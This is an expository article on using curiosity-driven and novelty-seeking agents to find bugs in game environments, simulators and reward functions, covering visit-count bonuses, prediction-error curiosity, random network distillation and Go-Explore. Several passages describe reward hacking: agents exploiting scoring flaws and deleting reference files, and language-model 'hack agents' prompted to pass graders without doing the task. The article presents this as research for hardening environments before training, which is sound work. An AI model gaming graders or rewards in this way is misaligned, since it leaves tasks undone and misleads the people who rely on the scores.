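# Using curiosity-driven agents to find exploitable bugs in environments and reward functions

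## Environment flaws, reward flaws and why agents that seek novelty find them

Curiosity-driven exploit search is a form of software testing. Developers put learning agents in a game, a simulator or an automatically graded programming task, reward them for reaching situations they have not met before, and then search the record for events that should have been impossible. Game studios have tried it to spare human testers some repetitive work. It also matters for training AI systems, because an agent trained in a faulty environment may learn to exploit the fault instead of learning the task.

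### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program, the agent, to make a sequence of decisions. The agent acts in an environment, which is the game, simulator or task container, including the rules for how it changes and its reward. At each step the environment is in some state (in a game, roughly the position and speed of everything on the map). The agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and a reward function returns a number. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. An episode is one complete run, from a starting state until the game ends or the time runs out.

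Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the reward the agent can expect in total. The textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines this total, the return, as

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99 a reward fifteen steps away keeps 86% of its value.

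That sum depends on the specified reward, which is the reward as written in code, and not on what the designer intended. An agent trained on the specified reward has no access to any other. Suppose a level gives 90 points for finishing and, through an oversight, one point per step for running in a circle. At γ = 0.99, circling forever earns a discounted total of 100 points, so circling is the better policy even for an agent standing at the finish line.

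### Four kinds of flaw

A specification flaw is anything in an environment or its reward function that allows or rewards something the designer did not intend. An exploit is a sequence of actions that uses such a flaw to gain reward or reach a forbidden state. Sorting flaws by where they occur is useful because their location largely determines which kind of search will find them.

Some flaws are in the environment's physics. In *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues (2021) built a small test level for the games company Electronic Arts. One wall looked like any other but lacked a collision mesh, the invisible surface that makes a wall solid, so a player could walk through it.

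Some environment flaws concern reachability. The physics works as written, but the map connects places that should be separate or traps players who should be free to leave. *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Gordillo, Bergdahl et al., 2021) describes a corner of a large game map where the slope of the walls let agents climb onto a platform that players were supposed to reach only by elevator.

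A reward term can favour the wrong behaviour in an environment that otherwise works perfectly. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks and scored each one on its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for legs or snake-like motion. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that he instead got tall, rigid creatures that reached high speeds by falling over, some of them somersaulting to travel further.

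Last, the grader can accept a wrong result. The grader, which papers often call a verifier, is the program that scores a finished task and so supplies the reward. Lehman and colleagues describe a trial of GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving variants of them, on a broken sorting program. The tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg's repair made the program always return an empty list, which counts as sorted. Comparing the output with that of a reference solution, one known to be correct, can also fail. In another GenProg experiment, the correct outputs were in text files. One candidate program deleted the files, and the test function then gave a perfect score to that candidate and all the others.

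### Exploits found by accident

Sims and the GenProg testers found loopholes without looking for them, because a procedure that keeps whatever scores highest will keep an exploit as readily as a skill. The best-documented case comes from the Atari game Q\*bert, in which a character hops between platforms while enemies pursue it.

*Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) compared training algorithms and was not meant to test games. It used evolution strategies, a method from the 1970s, guided only by the game score. The method starts with a neural network that plays the game, in this case one with about 1.7 million adjustable numbers. It makes several hundred copies, adds random noise to each, and lets each copy play one episode. It then averages the best 50, giving the highest scorers the most weight, and starts again from the average.

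On Q\*bert this produced two strange policies. In one, the agent collected some points, stopped trying to finish the level, and began jumping off the platform whenever it was next to an enemy. The enemy followed and died, and the agent repeated this for the rest of the episode. In the other, the agent completed the first level and then hopped around apparently at random. The game did not advance to the second level, the platforms blinked, and the score rose to nearly a million points. Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain why. According to Lehman and colleagues, the previous best score was around 24,000, and the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know of the bug.

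The two papers explain the jumping trick differently, which shows how unclear the line between kinds of flaw can be. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the agent loses a life but earns enough points for killing the enemy to win one back. On that account the program has no bug, only a scoring rule that lets the agent recover the life it gave up. Lehman and colleagues, who include two of the same Freiburg researchers, write that the game fails to count the death, which would be an ordinary programming error and would need a different repair.

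The million-point bug was also easy to miss. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained three policies on Q\*bert with their method and tested each in 30 episodes with slightly different openings. The best policy averaged about 263,000 points, and the other two about 16,700 and 5,100. Even the best one triggered the bug in only 8 of its 30 episodes. With two training runs instead of three, they might well have missed the bug.

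The usual reference for such accidents is the collection by Lehman and colleagues. Its organisers asked for anecdotes on the mailing lists of researchers who evolve programs and virtual creatures, received 90, and published 32, all told by people who had seen the events happen. The collection is good evidence that these accidents occur across many kinds of system, but it can't be used to estimate how common they are, because people don't submit anecdotes about simulators that weren't exploited. In one of the anecdotes, Robert Feldt tried in 1997 to evolve a controller for the cable brakes that stop aircraft on a carrier deck. Near-perfect controllers appeared almost at once, which made him suspicious of the simulator. The controllers were applying forces so large that the number overflowed and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress on the pilot. Feldt went on to propose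 using evolution deliberately to find bugs in software.

### Three searchers

Someone who looks for flaws on purpose has to choose an objective for the searching agent. The agent can maximise the specified reward, as in the accidents above, or it can maximise novelty. If the agent is a language model, the person can also just tell it to cheat.

An agent that maximises the specified reward is well suited to finding bad reward terms, and physics errors that lie on the way to a reward. In the level with the hollow wall, Bergdahl and colleagues rewarded an agent for getting closer to a set of goals, and it soon learned to walk through the wall. A scripted agent that followed a navigation mesh, a precomputed map of walkable ground, never discovered the shortcut. But reward maximisation narrows the search during training. At first the agents spread evenly over the level, and by the end they kept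 to a near-optimal path. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues, 2026) gives a starker example from a development version of the ice hockey game NHL 26. The researchers trained an agent 20 times, from different random starting points, to score against the computer-controlled goalkeeper, and all 20 runs ended in one of two shots. The developers would have had to fix the goalkeeper's weakness to both shots before this search was likely to find another.

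Such an agent is even less likely to find a flaw that gives no reward. It may stumble into one early on. In a version of the same small level with five planted traps, Bergdahl and colleagues' agents ran out of time at all five. But on a large map, a trained agent has no reason to go near a hole in a distant floor.

A novelty reward is a bonus for reaching states that the search has rarely or never visited, regardless of the specified reward. Novelty search is an older, related method from evolutionary computation. Lehman and Stanley (2011) argued in *Abandoning Objectives* that a score can mislead a search and keep it from reaching the goal the score stands for, so their method drops the score. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) describes the method as ranking each candidate by how much its behaviour differs from behaviours already seen, which it keeps in an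 archive. More generally, an archive is a stored set of states or behaviours already found, which a search can use to choose where to look next.

Gordillo and colleagues applied the same idea to game testing. They ran 320 agents on a map 500 metres square and rewarded them only for standing in places where few agents had stood before. They measured success by state coverage, which is the share of reachable states that the search has visited, given a stated way of dividing up the states. The agents covered 90% of the map in about 24 hours. They left the map through a wall from which the team had deliberately removed a collision box. They also found flaws that nobody had planted: the climbable corner, a way into a region meant to be sealed off, and a gap between two objects where agents got stuck until the physics engine threw them into the sky.

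Agents that seek novelty should find flaws because designers and testers spend most of their time where they expect players to go. The surviving flaws tend to lie elsewhere, and a bonus for rarely visited states pushes agents there. I see no serious objection to this argument for physics and reachability flaws, provided the flaw looks new under the chosen description of a state. Gordillo and colleagues described a state by the agent's position, to within five metres. In Q\*bert, the million-point bug happens on platforms the agent has already visited many times, so a bonus based on position would give the agent almost no reward for triggering it.

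Curiosity-driven agents are less suited to finding reward flaws. An agent that ignores the specified reward cannot show what that reward encourages. Many reward exploits also consist of repeating one high-reward behaviour, which a novelty reward stops reinforcing. Fuchs and colleagues raise a related difficulty, that a bias towards exploration reduces performance on the original goal. A curious agent may therefore be unable to carry out an exploit that takes skill.

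Novelty search also creates work for whoever reads the results, because most new states are harmless. It needs an oracle, a rule or judge that decides whether an observed event is a bug. Gordillo and colleagues let designers draw a boundary around the playable area and saved distinct trajectories that crossed it. *CCPT* (2022) trains agents that combine curiosity with imitation of human demonstrations, and uses the model to pick out likely bugs from the recorded play. The same problem arises when agents maximise reward. In the hockey game, a person still had to decide whether each high-scoring shot was an exploit or good hockey.

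A newer kind of searcher is the hack agent, a language-model agent told to earn a task's reward without doing the task. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models the instructions for 1,968 command-line tasks and a prompt to look for shortcuts past the grader, whose code the models could not read. At least one attempt succeeded on 323 of the tasks (16%). *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) later put the figure at 409 of 1,860 (22%). Both papers report the same three models and the same 3,632 successful hacks but count different numbers of distinct tasks in one family of benchmarks, so the higher rate probably does not reflect better attacks.

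Hack agents suit graders because they can read the task, guess what the grader is likely to check, and aim at that. Seeking coverage helps little here because a computer's file system has an enormous number of possible states, nearly all of them new but uninteresting. However, a hack agent pursues the reward, so it has no reason to report flaws that don't help it get the reward. The flaws it finds also depend on its ability. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, attacked 49 software-repair tasks and counted a task as hackable if its tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference solution. Claude Sonnet 4 could hack 22.4% of them, while the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 could hack 57.8% with the same prompt. The attack success rate, which is the share of attempts (or of tasks) in which a hack agent earns the reward by an exploit,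 therefore depends as much on the attacker as on the grader.

### Searching before training

Screening means searching an environment for exploits before the reinforcement-learning run starts. The steps follow from the kinds of flaw. A team defines what counts as a new state, rewards agents for reaching one, and chooses an oracle and a search method that can get to hard-to-reach states. Next it tests the reward terms and attacks the grader. It then fixes the flaws it found, confirms that reference solutions still pass, and repeats the search until another round no longer seems worthwhile.

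It is much less clear that all this can be done in advance. The case for trying is partly financial. Rajan argues that people who assemble training tasks should know what fraction of them reward a wrong answer before committing computing time, and the model calls for his checks on the 49 tasks cost $14.36. But some exploits may be reachable only after an agent has trained for a long time. In Q\*bert, Chrabaszcz and colleagues saved their policies after at most two hours of training and again after ten. At the earlier point, the best of the three averaged 8,000 points, so a two-hour screen with the same algorithm would have missed the exploit.

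## Rewarding an agent for reaching new states

A novelty reward needs a rule for deciding when two moments in a game count as the same state. Hardly any two moments match in every detail, so the tester picks a few features and ignores the rest. Researchers usually write this choice as a function φ(s), which takes the full state s and returns only those features. Two moments count as the same state if φ returns the same result for both.

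### What counts as a different state

Position is the simplest choice for φ. It works well for holes in walls and floors, because a player who goes through one ends up somewhere new. It fails for bugs that don't take the player to a new position, like the million-point bug in Q\*bert. Suppose a glitch lets a player copy a key by opening and closing a chest. A search that counts positions records only one more visit to the chest, so training gives the agent no reason to repeat the glitch. If φ includes the inventory, each new key makes a new state, so the agent can learn to copy keys.

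Similarly, if sliding along a certain wall makes a character accelerate without limit, a bonus for reaching new positions doesn't reward the acceleration itself. The agent gets the bonus only if the speed eventually carries the character somewhere new.

Each variable added to φ multiplies the number of states, so including everything is impractical. A map with 25,000 distinguishable positions has 250,000 states once φ also records ten levels of speed. Recording which of ten items the player carries multiplies that by 1,024, to 256 million. An agent could then earn bonuses for a very long time by carrying a lamp to positions it had already visited without one.

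Too much detail can also make the bonus useless. *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (Henaff, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) shows this on MiniHack, a set of small dungeon tasks. Each MiniHack observation contains a map, a text message and a list of statistics that includes the time step. The experiments used three versions of φ with an existing method that gives a bonus only when a state appears for the first time in an episode. With the full observation, the method failed completely because the time counter made every state unique. With position alone, the agent solved a task called MultiRoom but failed one called Freeze, and with the text message alone it did the reverse. A tester therefore has reason to run several searches, each with a description suited to one kind of bug.

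Finding bugs in switches and doors requires a state description that records their status. In *Curiosity Driven Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for 3D Game Testing*, Ferdous, Kifetew and colleagues (2025) used Lab Recruits, an open-source maze game in which buttons open and close doors. They left position out of the state and recorded whether each door was open and each button pressed. Their example level has three doors and four buttons, with five connections between them. One of their measures was the share of these connections that the agents had exercised. A button wired to the wrong door would show up in this record, but a map of visited positions might look normal. However, they measured coverage rather than how many bugs the agents found.

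Even experts can leave the interesting case out of φ. In the hockey study, Fuchs and colleagues distinguished scoring strategies by shot type and location, but their agent found ways to score without shooting. The software recorded a strategy only when the agent shot the puck, so it missed these goals until the researchers changed the definition.

### Counting visits

Once φ is fixed, the most direct novelty reward depends on n, the number of times the search has visited a state. Two common forms are

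bonus = β/n and bonus = β/√n

where β sets the size of the bonus. In ordinary reinforcement learning the agent receives this on top of the specified reward, and in a pure search for bugs it can be the only reward. After 100 visits the first form pays 1% of its original value and the second still pays 10%.

The square root comes from statistics, where uncertainty about an average shrinks as 1/√n. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof by Kolter and Ng that no bonus limited to β/n can guarantee near-optimal behaviour, because the agent explores too little. That guarantee concerns the specified reward, so it does not carry over directly to bug hunting. A bonus that shrinks more slowly is still useful there for finding bugs that need many attempts in the same place.

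Exact counts stop working when φ is a screen image, because the same image rarely appears twice. Bellemare and colleagues therefore estimated a count from a density model, a program that learns how probable each screen is, given the screens so far. Call the model's probability for a screen ρ just before it sees the screen and ρ′ just after. If the screen had a true count N out of a total T, these would be N/T and (N + 1)/(T + 1). Solving the two equations for N gives the pseudo-count

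N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

If one sighting raises the probability from 1% to 1.5%, the pseudo-count is about 2. If the probability rises only to 1.001%, the pseudo-count is about 990, so the screen is familiar. Bellemare and colleagues tried this on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with 24 trap-filled rooms on its first level and very few rewards. Their agent learned to get through 15 of the rooms within 50 million frames, at a time when most published agents scored close to zero.

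A drawback of estimated counts for testers is that the count for a state can rise even when the agent visits only similar ones. In the road-crossing game *Freeway*, the pseudo-count for reaching the far side rose slightly while the chicken only waited at the near side for a long period, because the two screens look partly alike. For the same reason, a small glitch on an otherwise familiar screen could get a high count the first time it appears.

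*#Exploration* (2016) instead converts each state to a short binary code, so that similar states share a code and a counter. The tester has to choose how coarse the codes should be. Henaff and colleagues represent each state as a learned vector rather than assigning it to a fixed group, and they give a large bonus when the vector points in a direction that was rare among earlier states in the episode. If every state had its own coordinate, the bonus would be roughly 1/n, where n is the number of times the agent has visited that state in the episode.

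### Prediction error

A different family of bonuses pays for surprise. A model tries to predict what will happen next, and the agent earns more when the prediction is worse. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, train two networks alongside the agent. One looks at two consecutive screens and guesses which action the agent took between them. This produces features φ that track what the agent can affect, since details such as leaves moving in the wind don't help with the guess. The other network takes the current features and the action and predicts the next features, φ̂. The bonus is

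bonus = (η/2) ‖φ̂(next state) − φ(next state)‖²

where η is a scaling constant and the double bars measure the distance between prediction and outcome.

Prediction error suits physics bugs better than counting does. A model trained on hundreds of examples of a character hitting walls predicts that the next wall will stop the character too. If the character passes through, the error is large at that moment, before the agent has reached any new place. The copied key could also earn a bonus if the features include the inventory display. The bonus fades as the model learns to predict the glitch.

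The choice of features matters here too. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists three properties that features should have. They should be compact, so that prediction is feasible; stable, so that the bonus does not shift because the features themselves are changing; and sufficient, meaning that they keep all the important information. Raw pixels are stable and sufficient but not compact, and agents that predicted pixels did badly across the games used to compare feature types. Pathak and colleagues' features are compact, but they may drop important things that the agent cannot immediately affect, so a tester could miss bugs that show up only in those things.

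In the same study, agents with no reward except prediction error played 54 games and simulations. One passed more than ten levels of *Super Mario Bros.* and found secret rooms. In two-player *Pong*, curious agents controlled both paddles and learned to keep the ball in play for longer and longer. Eventually the emulator began cycling through background colours at random and stopped responding to the agents' actions. The researchers had not set out to test the emulator, and a player trying to win points would have been less likely to keep a game going that long.

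### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, replaced prediction of the future with an easier task. They create a neural network f with random settings and never change it. They then train a second network, f̂, to reproduce the first one's output on the screens the agent sees. The bonus for a screen x is the remaining error:

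bonus = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The second network gets better at copying the output of f on screens like those it has trained on, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar screen. This works even though that output has no meaning in itself. The method needs no table of states, and it takes little compute because each screen goes through the networks once.

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the bonus rose when the character lost a life, narrowly escaped an enemy or picked up an object. It rose most when the agent first touched a torch. Agents trained on both the bonus and the game score reached a mean of 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for agents trained with the same learning algorithm but no bonus.

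Burda and colleagues let the agent's expected bonus continue past "game over". If death ended all future bonus, the agent would be discouraged from making a risky jump towards a suspected secret room. Agents trained on the bonus alone explored more rooms when it continued past death. The same setting would presumably help testers find bugs that lie beyond dangerous jumps.

Once the agents had collected the points they could get reliably, they also kept playing with dangerous objects, for example by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that these moments stay novel because they are hard to survive and therefore rare in an agent's experience. This behaviour is useful in a tester because the agent repeatedly attempts moves with awkward timing.

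The agents still struggled with long plans. To finish the first level, an agent must save two of its four keys for the last two doors and skip easier doors that would give an immediate reward. The agents rarely discovered this strategy. An exploit that requires saving a resource for many minutes would be similarly hard to find.

### The noisy television

Prediction errors can stay high for reasons unrelated to novelty. The standard example is a television showing static. No model can predict the next picture, so an agent rewarded for prediction error can keep watching the screen and receive a bonus indefinitely.

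*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) uses a small version in which the size of the trap is easy to calculate. Half of a 30 × 30 grid shows 200 new random binary pixels on every visit. The best guess is 0.5 for each pixel, which is always off by 0.5, so the distance between guess and picture never falls below √200 × 0.5 ≈ 7.07. In the predictable half, training can bring the error towards zero.

The failure also occurs in environments without a television. In the *Montezuma's Revenge* experiments, Burda and colleagues made the game repeat the agent's previous action at random, a common way to stop agents memorising a fixed sequence. They compared their method with a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen. The agent with that bonus averaged 400 points and ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, the random repeats made it impossible to predict whether one more step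 would carry the character across, so the error and the bonus stayed high.

Features that ignore everything outside the agent's control filter out distractions such as moving leaves or a television that runs by itself. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains that these features fail when the agent holds the remote control, because the agent's own actions then cause the static. Burda and colleagues tested this case by putting a television in a nine-room maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still found the goal after a long time.

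Random network distillation fixes the case of the two rooms. The agent sees both rooms often, and the fixed network always gives the same output for the same screen, so the prediction error falls. The method helps less if the noise keeps producing new pictures. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an agent with a random network distillation bonus spent two to four times as long in the room with the television as an agent trained to reach a goal. It also reached 91% state coverage, against 36% for the other agent, but much of the difference was the same room with different noise, so a tester who compared the two by coverage alone would have picked the wrong one.

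Researchers disagree about whether visit counts have this problem. Pathak and colleagues say they do, while *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* reports that counting reliably avoided noisy televisions in small grid worlds. Both can be right, because the answer depends on φ. In the *Curiosity-Critic* grid, counting squares gives 900 states regardless of the static, while counting pictures gives up to 2²⁰⁰ states in the noisy half alone.

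The other main remedy is to reward learning progress, measured as the fall in the model's prediction error after it sees an event. The model makes no progress on static, so over time the agent gets no reward for watching it. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) bases its exploration method on this idea. Burda and colleagues had considered such measures hard to scale because they take so much computation. In a bug search, a learning-progress bonus would also stop rewarding a glitch that occurs at random once the model had learned its frequency. This should do little harm, because the glitch would already have been logged.

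### Forgetting

Learned bonuses have a second weakness. The reward for a familiar state should only go down, but a neural network that trains mostly on recent screens can get worse at predicting older ones. Places the agent visited long ago then look new again.

*Never Forget* (2019) plotted the bonus from Pathak and colleagues' method at each location during training. At around episode 250 and again at around episode 2,150, the bonus jumped for paths the agent had already visited, and the agent went back over them. *Amplifying the Imitation Effect for Reinforcement Learning of UCAV's Mission Execution* (2019) reports the same fault in random network distillation and reduces it by storing old states and continuing to train the predictor on them. *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity* (2023) reports that forgetting increased when episodes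 grew longer or the environment never reset. A search that runs for days through a large game would therefore be exposed to forgetting. Storing visit counts in a table avoids the problem, because a state's count changes only when the agent visits that state again.

### How Gordillo and colleagues set up their search

Large games need a lot of testing. In slides for the talk *Towards Advanced Automated Game Testing with AI*, Gisslén and Tollmar quote a colleague at an Electronic Arts studio who said that testing all the maps and modes of the shooter *Battlefield V* for one hour took 2,304 hours of play, enough to occupy 288 people every day. Gisslén and Tollmar also co-wrote the study by Gordillo and colleagues, which chose plain visit counts over any learned bonus.

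The team built its 500-metre-square map with climbable walls, elevators and places that a player could reach only by a sequence of jumps. The character was 1.7 metres tall and could move, turn, jump and climb. The researchers deliberately added some bugs, including missing collision boxes and spots where a player would get stuck. They did not restrict the agents to a navigation mesh, which would have kept the agents away from many bugs that human players find.

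Each agent received 37 numbers as input, including its position, velocity and rotation, and the distance to and type of object along each of 12 rays around it. In some runs, it also received a first-person camera image. The novelty reward depended only on the agent's position.

The 320 agents ran on several machines and trained one shared policy. They also shared one list of visited points. At each new observation the software compared the agent's position with every point on the list. If the nearest point was more than 5 metres away, the position joined the list with a visit count N of 1. Otherwise the nearest point's count went up by one. The agent then received

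reward = 0.5 × (1 − N/500)

Gordillo and colleagues describe this reward as inversely proportional to the number of visits, but in their formula it falls linearly. A comparison with the two standard forms, both scaled to start at 0.5, shows that the difference is large.

| Visits N | 0.5 × (1 − N/500) | 0.5/√N | 0.5/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.499 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 250 | 0.25 | 0.032 | 0.002 |
| 500 | 0 | 0.022 | 0.001 |

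Because the reward falls in a straight line, a point stays worth visiting for hundreds of visits and then gives no reward. An episode had 3,000 steps and lasted a minute, so if every step counted as a visit, an agent that stood still would use up a point's reward in ten seconds. Because the agents shared the list, one agent's visits also lowered the reward for the other 319.

The team found the 5-metre threshold by trial and error. A smaller threshold makes the list longer and slower to search (halving it would roughly quadruple the number of points on a flat surface). With a larger one, agents have to travel too far before they earn another reward.

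The agents covered long distances largely because of restarts. The first episodes began near the middle of the map. Later ones began at points from the list, chosen with probability proportional to 1/N, so a point with 5 visits was 100 times as likely to be chosen as one with 500. The software left out points where the agent had been in mid-air. Without restarts, the agents would have had little incentive to cross the map, because their discount factor of 0.98 reduced a reward 250 steps away (five seconds of play) to less than 1% of its value.

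### What the agents found

In about 24 hours, the agents covered 90% of the roughly 25,000 points that the researchers estimated to be reachable. The researchers repeated the search five times, and the camera image improved the results. Agents that acted at random but used the same restarts reached only the easily accessible areas, even with more time. They never found the bridge that was the only way up in one challenge. On this map the agents needed to learn how to jump and climb, whereas in some Atari games random actions from saved states have beaten a learned bonus.

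Gisslén and Tollmar write that the final trained policy is unimportant and may even be useless, because the value lies in the data that agents produce during training. The team looked at those data in four ways.

The first was the designers' boundary around the playable area. An episode ended when an agent crossed it, and the software kept only paths that crossed at a new point, because storing every path would have taken too many resources. These paths showed several ways out of the map, including the wall with the missing collision box. They also showed the gap from which the physics engine threw agents into the sky. The team closed that gap, which was in an early version of the map.

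Designers could also mark regions inside the boundary that players were never supposed to enter. In one example, the agents got into only one of two such regions, and the stored paths showed where they got in.

The software also linked the visited points into a connectivity graph, with an arrow from one point to another wherever an agent had made that move. A designer could pick a start and a destination and see a route between them. One route exposed the climbable corner. After the team changed the slope of the walls there, the route went through the elevator.

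The last method counted how many episodes ended at each point. Every episode ended after one minute, so a point with far more endings than others was probably a place where agents got stuck. The method found every such place that the team had planted, as well as a gap between two platforms that the team had not planted.

| Flaw | Planted? | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Wall segment without a collision box | Yes | Path across the boundary |
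| Surfaces that freeze the character | Yes | Outliers among end positions |
| Gap from which the physics engine throws the character upwards | No | Path across the boundary |
| Gap between two platforms that traps the character | No | Outliers among end positions |
| Corner that lets the character bypass the elevator | No | Connectivity graph |
| Way into a closed region | Apparently not | Path into the region |

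### How far the result carries

The unplanted flaws are the stronger evidence, because the researchers did not know in advance where to look. But they are only a handful of examples from one map, which the researchers built themselves and could change. Gordillo and colleagues say that the 5-metre threshold also worked on other maps, but show no results from them. They did not have human testers search the same map, so nobody knows which flaws people would have found faster or which ones both people and agents would have missed. The 90% figure measures only how much of the map the agents reached, and they could still miss a bug at a point they visited if triggering it takes a particular action.

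All the flaws in the table changed where a character could go or whether it could move, as one would expect from a search that rewards and records position. The key-copying glitch would have earned no reward. A hole leading into a space less than 5 metres deep would also have earned none, since every position inside could fall within range of an existing point. The gap that threw agents upwards suited this reward because each further 5 metres of height counted as a new position. The reward could therefore encourage agents to get thrown again, at least until they crossed the boundary.

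The researchers also suggest that such agents could trigger crashes and drops in frame rate, but they report no test of this. The logs also contained velocities and actions, so a tester could have searched them for impossible speeds, though the agents had no incentive to produce any.

Finally, people had to draw the boundary, mark the closed regions, choose which routes to inspect on the graph and decide whether an outlier was an unintended trap or part of the design. For example, agents got stuck in a pit that the designers had built to trap players. The end-position counts flagged both this pit and the accidental gap between the platforms, and with no automatic way to identify bugs, only someone who knew the design could tell them apart.

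## Choosing a search method: saved states, diverse populations and human play

Gordillo and colleagues' agents had to learn to run, jump and climb while they searched, and restarting from earlier positions helped spread them across the map. Some other search methods keep the restarts but drop the learning. Others guide the agents with something besides novelty, such as a second objective, recorded human play or a written description of the task. These methods suit different kinds of games and bugs.

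### Random actions from saved states

Go-Explore, a 2019 exploration algorithm first used on Atari games, keeps an archive of states it has reached, returns to a promising one and explores from there. The original version had a second phase that trained an agent to imitate the best runs so that it could repeat them reliably. *Go-Explore Complex 3D Game Environments for Automated Reachability Testing* (Lu, Georgescu and Verwey, 2022) omits that phase because a tester needs a record of reachable places, not a skilled player.

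Their version repeats this loop:

1. Read the agent's position. If it is more than K metres from every position in the archive, add it. The default was K = 1.
2. If the agent has taken 128 steps since its last restart, pick a position from the archive and restart the agent there.
3. Otherwise, take a random action.

The loop has no reward and no neural network. The choice of restart position is the only thing that directs the search, and Lu and colleagues tried two rules for it. Under the visit-count rule, which Gordillo and colleagues had also used, the chance of picking a position s is proportional to

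1/n(s)

where n(s) is the number of visits to s. The other rule relies on the navigation mesh, the game's precomputed map of walkable ground. Before the search starts, the software samples points from the mesh as goals. It crosses off a goal once an agent has come within a metre of it. The chance of picking s is then proportional to

1/d(s)

where d(s) is the distance from s to the nearest remaining goal. A saved position 2 metres from an unreached goal has 50 times the chance of one that is 100 metres away.

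The goal rule can waste a lot of time. If a misplaced rock seals off a goal, the search keeps restarting beside the rock. Lu and colleagues therefore also tried a weighted mix of the two rules.

The experiments used three maps built in Unreal Engine 5, a widely used game engine. The small map was about 100 metres square and contained two deliberate bugs. The large map was a city 1.5 kilometres square, and the third was a multi-level map with difficult terrain. Sixteen agents, which could not see or touch one another, shared one archive. Each experiment ran with four random seeds, for 200,000 steps on the small map and 10 million on the other two.

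The search consistently found both planted bugs. One let agents climb the boundary wall and fall off the map, and the other let them walk into a solid block. Searching the small map took about 30 minutes. Searching the 1.5-kilometre city took 10 hours on a single rented machine and didn't need a graphics processor. Gordillo and colleagues' 320 agents took about 24 hours for a ninth of the area, although the two studies used different games and measured coverage differently.

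For comparison, Lu and colleagues trained agents with random network distillation, the novelty bonus based on copying a fixed network, and ran others that acted at random from the normal starting point. Both kinds of agent made little progress on the two larger maps.

The restart rules performed about equally well on the small map. In the city, the goal rule reached the mesh points soonest but found far fewer distinct positions than the visit-count rule, probably because mesh points lie where designers expect players to walk. Goals therefore suit a team that mainly wants to confirm that players can get everywhere they should, while a team looking for holes has reason to give more weight to visit counts.

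### Flagging suspicious positions

The software also uses the navigation mesh to sort the results. It treats positions within 3 metres of the mesh as expected and marks those farther away as possible bugs. On the small map, a cluster of marked points showed where agents had climbed the south wall. In the city, marked points showed where agents had escaped the intended geometry. On the multi-level map, agents had reached the tops of large structures and fallen into unexpected regions.

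Goals still unreached when the search ends may indicate the opposite fault, where a place that should be accessible is blocked. A novelty search can't detect this without a list of expected places, because it has no record of the places it missed.

The 3-metre rule takes little computation, but it can mark a roof where players are allowed to stand if the mesh leaves that roof out, and it can miss a hole under the floor that is less than 3 metres deep. Lu and colleagues do not report how many separate flaws they found on the larger maps or how many marked positions were harmless. Their study therefore shows that the method covers ground quickly, but not how much checking people must still do.

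### Why random actions beat a learned bonus

To check whether the method's advantage came entirely from the restarts, Lu and colleagues let agents trained with random network distillation restart from the archive in the same way. These agents did better than the random ones at first, but their progress slowed and they finished behind. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that exploration habits learned early in training do not carry over to later parts of the map, perhaps because the agents still prefer areas that once gave them a bonus.

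Random actions can be enough when the search restarts from saved states. Suppose a tower has five ledges, and a random agent has a 1% chance of reaching the next ledge before it restarts. Its chance of making all five moves in a row is one in 10 billion. If the archive saves each ledge and the search always restarts from the highest one, the climb takes about 500 attempts on average. Real searches need more because they also restart from many other states, but they still need far fewer attempts than a search without an archive.

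The choice of restart position matters too. Lu and colleagues found that restarting from saved positions chosen uniformly at random worked much better than always beginning at the start, but not as well as choosing them by visit counts.

Gordillo and colleagues got the opposite result, with random actions from saved positions doing worse than trained agents on their map. Both studies favoured restarting from rarely visited positions, so the restart rule does not explain the difference, but the interval between restarts might. An agent that falls off a ledge loses at most 128 steps in one study and up to 3,000 in the other. Gordillo and colleagues also did not restart agents in mid-air. The published loop of Lu and colleagues does not exclude mid-air positions, so agents in that study may have been able to restart halfway through a jump. Neither study varied these settings. Since random actions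 need no training, a team could try them first, with short restart intervals, and train a curious agent only if the search stalls.

The method requires a game that can return to an earlier state, and Lu and colleagues could save and restore their simulator. Their archive for the city held about 200,000 positions in roughly 1 megabyte, because each entry was only a set of coordinates. If doors, inventory or enemies matter, each entry has to be a full snapshot, which takes more space. An online game that keeps part of its state on a remote server may not allow snapshots.

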